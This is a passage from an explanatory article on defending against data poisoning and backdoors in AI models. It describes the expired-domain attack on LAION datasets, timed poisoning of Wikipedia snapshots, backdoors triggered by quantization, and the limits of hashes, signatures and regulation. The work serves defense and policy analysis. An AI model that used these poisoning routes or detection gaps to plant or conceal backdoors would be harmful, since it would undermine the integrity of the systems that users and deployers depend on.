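The detector in the fifth step should examine the exact version of the model that the company will install. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, a process called quantization. NIST cites work showing that an attacker can prepare a language model that appears benign at full precision and becomes harmful after quantization, so a scan of the original would miss the harmful behavior.

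The map in the last step follows another NIST recommendation, to treat models as untrusted components and limit the damage their outputs can do. This helps even if every detector fails. If an attack succeeds, a method called poison forensics can use the records from the first step to trace the attack back to the training examples that caused it.

### Poisoning a dataset for $60

The first step addresses an attack described in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images there, and people who download the dataset later will get the replacements.

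LAION-400M lists about 408 million images. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of them, or about 41,000, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that ten datasets linked to and recorded the requests they received. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions but can choose to replace images whose captions already suit the attack. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 LAION-400M images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model then misclassified a chosen image in the way the attacker intended 60% of the time. This was targeted poisoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a backdoor would work at the same poisoning rate.

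The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of a file changes. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for every image, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added the check to the most popular download program.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard 62% of the images still available. A more tolerant fingerprint would keep more of them, but an attacker could design poisoned images to match it. Hash checks also can't detect poison that was already in an image when the maintainer recorded its hash.

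Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can insert text just before a copy is made and leave moderators too little time to remove it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English version would end up in the copy. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to insert the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to backdoor a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would make this difficult. Waiting a day before finalizing each copy would help, because 50% of reversions happen within five minutes of the edit and about 90% happen within a day.

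Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. The only suspicious domain in the 2018 dataset was showing advertisements. NIST lists real poisoning cases, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new inputs after release, and NIST doesn't describe a hidden trigger in any of them.

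### What a signature proves

Hashes also protect finished models. The supplier signs a hash of the model's files, and the buyer recomputes the hash and checks the signature. This is useful because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, according to OpenSSF, a group that works on open-source security. In April 2025, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its tool for signing models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The Coalition for Secure AI approved its own paper on the subject, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), that September.

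According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a valid signature shows that the model is exactly what its creators intended. The signature will still be valid if the creators planted a backdoor, like the malicious trainer in the BadNets scenario, or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Checking the signature detects changes made to the weights on the way to the buyer, but not a bit that an attacker flips in memory after the computer has loaded the file.

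Malicious code in a model file is a separate danger from a backdoor in the weights, which acts only through the model's outputs. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that the computer runs as soon as it loads the file. That code could steal passwords even if nobody ever runs the model.

A security scanner can look for suspicious instructions in a model file, and a format that stores only numbers excludes them. But a backdoor can get past both defenses because it is in the network's weights, which are numbers. NIST says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding poisoned weights requires new methods.

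### What official texts ask for

NIST's taxonomy lists most of the defenses in the table, but notes that most backdoor defenses were built for image classifiers with fixed triggers. It cites tests on malware classifiers in which Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering failed against clean-label backdoors, and it calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem. NIST deliberately leaves organizations to decide how to act on these findings, so the taxonomy doesn't require anyone to run a detector.

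It also describes the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as "information-theoretically undetectable", which overstates their 2022 result, since those proofs cover only efficient tests.

The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They recommend hashes, signatures for every revision of the data, a record of changes that nobody can secretly rewrite, and filtering before training. They also advise buyers to ask model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, though a supplier could truthfully certify this without ever checking for poison. The guidance concentrates on data and doesn't ask buyers to scan finished models for backdoors.

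Two pieces of its advice work poorly against backdoors. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that using 100 times as much clean data had little effect on a fine-tuning attack. It also suggests that abrupt changes in performance point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift, but a backdoored model may show neither until someone uses the trigger.

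Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their behavior. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples.

These requirements don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts has until 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

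None of these texts explicitly requires backdoor detection. Article 15 comes closest, since a provider that builds on someone else's pretrained network could reasonably scan it to detect model poisoning. But the Article doesn't specify a method or an acceptable error rate, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a provider argue that signatures and data controls are enough.
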